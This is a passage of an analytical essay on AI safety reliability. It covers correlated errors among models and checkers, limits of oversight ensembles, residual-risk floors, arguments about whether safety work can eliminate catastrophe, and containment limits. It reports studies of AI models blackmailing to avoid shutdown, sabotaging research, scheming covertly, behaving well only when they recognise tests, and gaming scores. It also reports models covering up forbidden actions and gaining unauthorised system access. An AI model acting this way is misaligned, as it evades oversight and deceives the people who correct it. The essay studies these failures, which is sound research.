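Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of the 69 programs requested, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to use the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them, which is different if the points form an obtuse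 triangle. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

### Whether language models share their mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

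*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. It also found that models grade similar models too generously. A Qwen model acting as judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions.

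Correlation can rise without an increase in shared failures. In the example of the three checks, suppose developers reduce each check's other misses from 0.9% to 0.1% but don't change the shared ones. The correlation between two checks rises from 0.1 to 0.5, yet the two fail together slightly less often than before. Stronger models' errors may be more correlated partly because the mistakes unique to each model disappeared first. Wrong answer keys also raise the measured correlation, since two models that both give the true answer to a mislabelled question appear to share an error. But whatever the cause, the errors that remain in strong models are the ones another strong model is least likely to catch.

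Not every comparison fits the trend. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' responses deviated on 62 tasks. The deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated (correlation 0.12), while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel of similar judges is worth. Nine models from seven families judged, for instance, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

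n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. Even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

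Correlations between pairs cannot show how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three checks each err half the time, and no two of them have correlated errors. If the three are fully independent, they all err together one time in eight. But if the number that err is always odd, all three can err together one time in four, and if it is always even, they never do. Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations. A voting rule that chooses among these models' answers could therefore be right on at most 94.8% of these problems.

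On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models was always right. When Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will often be right by luck, so such results can make a group look better informed than it is. It is also hard to tell which model to believe. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong had usually picked the same wrong option.

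### Accuracy or independence

A developer choosing a second model can look for one that makes fewer mistakes or one that makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula to separate the two effects. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

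p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while keeping it at 0.36 and lowering both error rates to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small benefit from lowering the correlation in 15 open models. Pairing models from different families lowered it from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Shared errors did not fall at all with another method of reading the models' internal activity.

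These models made many mistakes, though, and correlation accounts for a larger share of joint misses when mistakes are rare. If two of the checks each miss 1% of errors, the first term of the formula is one in 10,000 and the second, which comes from the correlation, is about one in 1,000. Correlation then accounts for nearly all their joint misses, so independence matters most for the very reliable systems that dangerous uses require.

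### Seven techniques, seven ways to fail

The same question arises for techniques for making AI systems behave well. Dung and Mai compare seven of them. Three train a model on feedback from people, from another AI system that follows written principles, or from a supervisor less capable than the model (weak-to-strong generalisation). In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a network that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and adjusts them. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, and their combined work trains a stronger one.

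In the table, "yes" means that a technique may well fail under the condition on the left.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | no | no | no | unclear | no | yes | yes |
| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
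| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| AI systems collude | no | yes | yes | yes | no | unclear | no |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Training for good behaviour generalises dangerously | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

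The three feedback techniques are cheap and fit easily into current training, but they share five of the seven failure conditions, so using all three together may add much less protection than it seems to. Debate and representation engineering share only the last condition, so Dung and Mai recommend studying whether developers can combine them. They also argue that a technique with more failures can be more useful than one with fewer, if its failures occur under different conditions. If one check misses 1% of errors, adding a second that independently misses 10% cuts the total misses tenfold, while adding one that misses the same 1% has no effect.

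Dung and Mai describe their analysis as exploratory, and the entries in their table are judgements, not measurements. Some are doubtful even by their own account. For example, the table marks iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write in the text that it may be prone to both. Even when two techniques share a condition, they may fail in different cases when it arises. Techniques with none of the seven conditions in common may also share one that isn't listed. However, Dung and Mai do cite a real example of a shared failure, an experiment in which human feedback, training on good examples and training against attacks, even in combination, could not remove a planted trigger from a model.

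### Where different mistakes come from

Using models from different companies does not guarantee different mistakes. Each of the three most correlated pairs on Kohli's panel combined models from different developers. Changing the architecture may not help much either. Goel and colleagues found tentative signs of this in language models, and the Go program built on a transformer was still vulnerable to the ring attack. Ron and colleagues list shared training text as one possible cause of the failures their agents had in common. Asking Kohli's judges to write out their reasoning raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

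Adding weaker models for variety can also reduce accuracy, because they may outvote a stronger one. On a hard test, Chen found that three models voting together did 10 percentage points worse on average than the best of the three. But when Chen matched the models for accuracy, a mixed group did 2.7 points better than repeated answers from the best single model.

Checking a model with a different method is more promising than checking it with another model. A few lines of code that calculate the nim-sum do not have the neural network's trouble with Nim, and running a program can reveal a mistake that everyone who read its code missed. People may also add variety. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Kohli estimates that a human panel is about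 twice as independent as the panel of models. But people can make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, and people and image classifiers sometimes give the same wrong label to an altered photograph. A reviewer who sees the model's answer first may also adopt its mistake.

Developers can also search for shared mistakes directly, as hardware engineers do when they look for a single fault that could disable several backup parts. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key. They give two models a pair of statements of which exactly one is true, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one, because without an answer key those responses look the same as correct ones.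 On three datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on was false, but the test could prove only 2% to 11% false.

### A group is also a bounded mind

A group of checkers is itself a bounded system with its own blind spots, and adding another checker creates a larger system with the same problem. An opponent who can run the whole group may be able to construct a case that defeats it, just as with a single predictor. Some failures will therefore remain, but they may be rare or minor. If each new checker independently catches 90% of the errors that got past the others, three more checkers reduce the remaining errors a thousandfold, without any checker having to be perfect.

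Majority voting can greatly reduce failures even when programs' failures are correlated. Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three of their programs, using a majority vote. Single programs failed an average of 387 times per million inputs, while groups of three averaged 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times per million, and the worst group 419 times. That one program accounted for more than half of all single-program failures, so much of the gain came from outvoting it. The vote could not help where at least two members of a group failed on the same inputs.

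A group's blind spots may therefore be very small, but this is hard to prove. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot establish independence for programs that must almost never fail. Testing the group as a whole is no easier because, by the rule of three, it would take billions of tests without a failure to show that failures are rare enough. An attacker with copies of all the checkers can also search for inputs that they all miss.

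## Whether safety work can only reduce failures to a core

If every group of checkers has blind spots of its own, safety work seems bound to end at an irreducible core, the failures that no further work would remove. The reasoning runs like this:

1. Every bounded system has at least one blind spot.
2. An AI system's developers, with all their tests and monitors, form a bounded system.
3. However much work they do, there is therefore some failure that they miss.
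4. There is therefore some failure that they miss however much work they do.
5. Some of the failures they miss are serious.

The claims about bounded systems are hard to dispute if a system may face any possible problem. But a checker's blind spot lets a failure through only if the AI system makes an error there. An inspector who cannot tell red from green will never pass a miscoloured part in a factory that paints everything blue. A general-purpose model that answers billions of questions very probably makes some errors that its checkers cannot detect, but this is a judgement about such models and does not follow from logic alone.

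Even if some failure remains after any amount of safety work, it doesn't follow that a particular failure survives all of it. Inferring the second claim from the first is a quantifier shift. Suppose a program has an endless list of faults and its developers fix one a day, in order. Infinitely many faults remain every day, but fault 1,000 is fixed on day 1,000, and every other fault is eventually fixed too. No fault is permanent, so the core of failures that no amount of work can remove is empty.

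A program may never improve even if its core is empty, meaning that no particular failure is permanent. If each repair introduces one new fault on average, developers can remove every fault they find and still have as many as before. So it matters less to users whether a particular failure is permanent than whether the failure rate has a floor above zero that no amount of work can lower.

### Telling a floor from a slow decline

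Suppose developers measure how often a model fails after different amounts of safety work, w. The table compares two possible curves for the failure rate, in percent. One is 10 × w^(−0.3), which falls towards zero. The other is 0.5 + 9.5 × w^(−0.324), which never falls below 0.5%.

| Units of work | Failure rate with no floor | Failure rate with a floor of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
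| 100 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.16% | 0.61% |

With 1,000 test questions at each stage, the developers could not tell which curve their failure rate was following. After 1,000 units of work, they should expect about 13 failures on one curve and 15 on the other, and chance alone commonly changes such a count by three or four. The curves are far apart after a million units, but few developers can do a thousand times as much work just to find out which one applies.

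A larger test would separate these two curves sooner, but no test could rule out a floor, because any results that fit a curve with no floor also fit a curve whose floor is low enough. Measurements can only show that a floor, if there is one, is probably no higher than the lowest measured rate.

Researchers can just as easily see a floor where there is none. When the failure rate stops falling, it may be only because one method has reached its limit. Faulty tests also produce false floors. If 2% of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail 2% of the time. Part of the 90% ceiling for image classifiers had a similar cause, since some of the altered pictures no longer matched their labels.

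### A century of small risks

The distinction matters a great deal when the failure is a catastrophe. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the risk of a catastrophe in each year, given that none has happened yet. The chance of escaping one for n years is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − rₙ)

If the risk stays at 1% a year, the chance of escaping for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, so the chance of escaping forever is about 98%.

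If no single year's risk is 100%, there is some chance of escaping forever only if the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The risk therefore has to approach zero fast enough. A risk of 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on approaches zero, but the total grows without limit.

| Yearly risk | Chance of a catastrophe within 100 years | Chance of a catastrophe eventually |
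|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year | 5% | 100% |
| Halves from 1%, but never falls below 0.01% | 3% | 100% |
| Halves from 1% every year | 2% | 2% |

The last column can mislead. For example, if the risk in year n is 1% divided by n, a catastrophe is certain eventually, but the chance that one has happened takes about 10³⁰ years to reach one half. Over a century, whether the risk has a floor matters much less than how high the floor is and how quickly the risk falls to it.

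Ten years without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone decide which row of the table applies. The chance of such a decade is 90% if the annual risk stays at 1%, and 98% if it starts at 1% and halves every year. Someone who first thought these two cases equally likely should, after that decade, consider the halving only 52% likely.

### What alignment training has achieved

Nobody can directly measure the yearly risk of an AI catastrophe, but researchers can measure how often models misbehave in tests, and training has greatly reduced some of these rates. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied covert actions, in which a model secretly works against what people want from it. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written rules before it acts. Feakins and colleagues report that this reduced scheming from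 over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that developers may have to accept the rest as residual risk. The reduction is impressive, but two measurements can't show whether further work would bring the rate down to zero or whether it would level off above zero.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer series of attempts at Anthropic. Earlier tests had placed models in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer, and models from several companies sometimes did so. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on various kinds of text and measured how often it then chose to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the size of each dataset in tokens, which are short chunks of text.

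| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| An AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI behaving well and giving its reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with reasons | about 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advising users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had surprisingly little effect, even though the situations closely resembled the tests; the explanations mattered more. The advice data also had to be written carefully. In the full procedure, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. When Kutasov and colleagues left out that step, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training.

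Training on dilemmas similar to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which examine a model in many other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. In effect, a known failure becomes one that the test can no longer detect. The model trained on advice did best in the audits, although its training data looked least like the tests. In that data, the user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to explain what would be right.

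Even a measured failure rate of zero can be wrong. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's misbehaviour on Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a later model's 0% score applies only to the tests they have.

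*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is gloomier. It reports that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who rely on reading it may catch fewer failures. If that continues, the rate of undetected failures could rise even if the models behave no worse.

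Developers can improve how well alignment training carries over to new situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their "model spec", a written description of how they should behave, before giving them alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the spec. Li and colleagues used the method to reduce misbehaviour of the kind Kutasov and colleagues studied. Their result suggests that poor generalisation is at least partly due to particular training methods, so poor generalisation is weak evidence that some failures will always remain.

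### Failures that nobody has measured

AI systems that do safety research could greatly reduce the resources this work requires. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to work on, including deception, inventing claims and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and kept improving them. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities did not count.

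Chen and colleagues measured progress as the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 72% on a test closes 12/40, or 30%, of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The gains largely held in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed methods, the agents outperformed the best human method after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because only they could revise their methods, but they cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the humans.

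On sycophancy, at least, the agents rarely came close to eliminating the failure. In two comparisons, their full set-up closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% in audits covering all ten failures, while the version Anthropic released, which had far more alignment training, scored 72%. This is a strong result for about 2,400 training examples, but both versions still had plenty of room for improvement on failures that researchers already knew about.

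Chen and colleagues point out that their agents need a test to improve on, and that new or rare failures may not have one. They suggest training a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier ones, which could reduce this blind spot but would itself miss some failures. They also expect slower progress on problems that appear only when an agent works for days, because each experiment takes much longer. They caught the agents cheating with 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score.

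Researchers keep finding new failures. A year after the first reports of blackmail, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described four more kinds of misbehaviour in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These findings could mean that new faults are replacing old ones, or only that researchers are looking in more places, which can raise the number of known failures even while the total falls.

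Success with current models may also be a poor guide to later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about the future. These views are consistent because a failure rate is measured on a particular model in particular conditions, and the risk of a catastrophe in any year depends on the models people are using that year.

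### Rare failures and many users

Großmann argues that alignment is "not solvable", meaning that nobody can reliably guarantee it across open-ended use. Narrow and well-specified problems may be solvable, and Großmann accepts that the worst-case theorems do not make every restricted system hard to check. The claim is more modest than it sounds, because developers might be unable to guarantee that a model never fails even if its failures had become too rare for anyone to notice.

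Großmann argues against settling for nearly perfect alignment because rare failures add up. If a system is used a billion times a day and fails once in a million uses, it fails 1,000 times a day. Lowering the failure rate does not necessarily reduce the number of failures. If developers halve the rate every year while use triples, the number of failures grows by half every year.

One failure can also cause others, for example if an AI system copies itself or passes false information to other systems. Suppose each failure causes R further failures on average, and each of those causes R more. One initial failure then leads to an expected total of

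1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R)

failures if R is less than 1, and the total has no limit if R is 1 or more. With R = 0.9 the total is 10, and with R = 0.5 it is 2. Reducing R from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore prevents as many failures as making initial failures five times rarer. Großmann adds that competition may favour systems that perform better at the expense of alignment, in which case a failure rate could rise again after developers had brought it down.

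This is a good argument against being satisfied with a low failure rate, but the harm each failure does also matters. A rate per use that leads to a thousand failures a day can be good enough when the failures are bad restaurant recommendations, but far too high when they are successful attacks on hospitals.

Großmann also argues that even perfectly aligned systems could do harm together. In one study he cites, organisations made up of AI agents whose models had been trained to follow Claude's constitution were better than single agents at achieving business goals but worse by ethical standards. Police software is a simpler example of how harm can build up without being visible in any single decision. If the software sends more officers to one district, they record more crime there, and the software uses those records to send still more officers. Checking its predictions against the recorded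 crimes would not reveal the problem. Großmann concludes that waiting for someone to solve alignment could delay protections that society already needs. His case against waiting makes sense whether or not any failures are permanent.

### When the remaining risk is acceptable

van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, ask what to do if some misalignment will always remain. They are writing about robots that keep learning after people start to use them. They consider full alignment impossible because people disagree about who should choose a robot's values and which values to choose, because values change, and because designers may be unable to teach them fully. These are good reasons to expect misalignment, but they do not prove that it is inevitable. Some of them say only that something might go wrong, and a robot can avoid crushing people's feet without anyone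 having settled what human values are.

Van Lier and colleagues give the example of a playground. Children will fall however carefully someone designs it, so designers limit the height of the equipment, put something soft underneath and avoid sharp edges. Van Lier and colleagues argue that the risk from an AI system is acceptable only if it is limited, justified and open to revision. Whether it is limited depends on how likely and severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be repaired. A fairly frequent failure may be tolerable if its effects are small and easy to repair, but in their view a low probability does not make a catastrophe acceptable.

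A small risk can still be unfair. A warehouse robot might injure very few people, all of them night workers who had no say in whether the company bought it. Justifying the risk means asking who bears it and who gets to accept it. The decision also has to remain open to revision because conditions change. In hotter summers, children have burned themselves on playground equipment that seemed safe when it was installed.

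Regulators already use part of this approach. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that the residual risk is acceptable, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework calls for organisations to compare residual risk with an explicit tolerance. Neither fully defines "acceptable". British safety law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", a rule that Feakins and colleagues recommend for AI. Under this rule, the people responsible keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

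The rule works well for ordinary hazards but is hard to apply when the possible harm is the end of humanity. Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity then seems infinite, however small the probability. If it really were infinite, no finite cost would be disproportionate, and nobody could ever stop working to reduce the risk. The rule can therefore guide decisions about such risks only if people treat even that harm as finite. The standard of van Lier and colleagues has a related problem, because if no probability of catastrophe is low enough to accept, it rules out every system for which a catastrophe is conceivable.

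They would introduce robots in stages, first in public settings and later in homes, and stop or change course if the risks proved unacceptable. This is a sensible way to find errors nobody foresaw, provided people can recover from the early errors.

### The doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), argue that if a serious failure is certain, safety work may make matters worse. They imagine a rock climber who is sure to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall, so it might turn a few broken bones into a fatal accident. The version for AI has these premises:

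1. A safety failure will happen. (They suggest counting only events that kill at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the world to be.
3. People should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if they provide safety measures than if they don't.
4. Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

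Together these premises imply that people should not provide AI safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle and ask readers who find the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to reject. The argument does not apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because clean instruments do not become more powerful and more dangerous over time.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the certainty of failure. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a late one would kill a million. If safety measures only postpone the failure, they multiply the deaths by 100. But suppose they also reduce the probability that it ever happens from 1 to p. The expected number of deaths is then p × 1,000,000, which is below 10,000 if p is below 1%. More generally, safety measures reduce the expected deaths if

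p < (deaths from an early failure) / (deaths from a late failure)

This standard is demanding. A yearly risk that starts at 1% and halves every year, for a total of 2%, would meet it if a late failure were less than 50 times as deadly as an early one, but not if it were 100 times as deadly.

Cappelen and colleagues therefore say that expecting fewer disasters is not an adequate answer. An optimist has to believe that safety will improve faster than the danger grows, and they doubt this because safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, whose reliability can improve only so far. Getting close to perfect safety also takes increasingly fine control, whereas causing damage takes hardly any. Powerful AI might help with defence, but even if attack and defence were evenly matched on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous.

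The appeal to fallible people repeats the irreducible-core argument and has the same gap. A system can be more reliable than any of its parts, as long as the parts don't all fail on the same cases. Failure is certain in the long run only if the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to fear this, but they do not show that it must happen.

Other critics deny that the first failure is what matters. Cappelen and colleagues discuss a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they obviously should, even though the first successful attack will then be larger. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but reply that AI differs because the later disasters are not certain. A small failure might lead to precautions that prevent a large one, while a good safety record might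 attract money that brings the large one sooner.

This reply exposes a weakness in their argument. If people go on building more powerful systems after a small failure, withholding safety measures adds a small disaster without preventing the large one. Withholding them helps only if the small failure stops the work or makes people much more careful. Yet when critics suggest that people could learn from a larger failure, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this learning could keep up with the growing danger. Their argument therefore assumes that people learn much more from small failures than from large ones.

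They are also sceptical about reducing the damage of a failure once it happens. Throwing a stone into a pond easily makes ripples, but cancelling them is very hard, and nobody can bring back the dead. They add that such measures could make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the expected damage if damage grows faster and faster over time. For example, if a failure in year t causes t² units of damage, a failure in year 10 causes 100 units. An even chance of a failure in year 5 or year 15 has the same average date, but the expected damage is (25 + 225)/2 = 125 units.

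Cappelen and colleagues concede that handles fixed to the rock would help the climber get higher but would also give her something to grab as she fell. A fall from higher up might then do less harm, which would cast doubt on the premise that higher falls are worse.

### Limiting what an error can do

Such handles support the view that catastrophes can be eliminated even if errors are permanent. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard and, if they cannot, try to reduce either its likelihood or the severity of its consequences. Reducing severity is especially useful against blind spots because it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which errors will happen.

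Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay suppliers from an account that never holds more than £10,000, and a person checks the payments and refills the account once a week. The agent might pay the wrong supplier every time, for a reason that neither its developers nor any monitor could have foreseen, but the company would lose at most £10,000 before the next check. Similarly, people can live with animals that don't share their values. A farmer doesn't need to know what a bull will do next, only that it can't get through the fence. Van Lier and colleagues want robots to be predictable in this way, so that people know the limits of what a robot can do even when its individual actions surprise them.

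The objection about ripples applies mainly to cleaning up after a failure. The limit on the account works before any harm occurs and requires no skill at the critical moment. It can still fail in other ways. If a million companies use copies of the same agent and all the copies make the same mistake in the same week, the losses could reach £10 billion, even though no account ever held more than £10,000. A limit on one system therefore has to be combined with a limit on how many systems can fail at once.

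The restrictions around a model may also have gaps. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests with their usual safeguards deliberately switched off, and they reached the internet because another company had misconfigured its test environment. Anthropic blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. A model that looks for gaps will find them much more often than it would by chance. If the restrictions have a gap in 1% of tests and a model tries to get past them in 1% of tests, both would happen in only one test in 10,000 if the two were independent.

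Some harms are also hard to contain because they consist only of information. Großmann imagines a model that refuses to attack software. While helping someone write a secure chat program, it notices a previously unknown flaw in widely used code and avoids it with an unusual workaround. A careful reader of the program may then guess where the flaw is. Limiting the model's access to money or machines would not prevent this, and hiding such clues might make the model worse at writing secure programs.

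Limits also make a system less useful, which creates constant pressure to loosen them. An agent that can spend only £10,000 a week cannot do the purchasing for a hospital. After a year without a serious mistake, its owners may feel justified in raising the limit to £1 million. But 52 good weeks are compatible with a failure rate of about 6% a week, and the next failure could cost 100 times as much.
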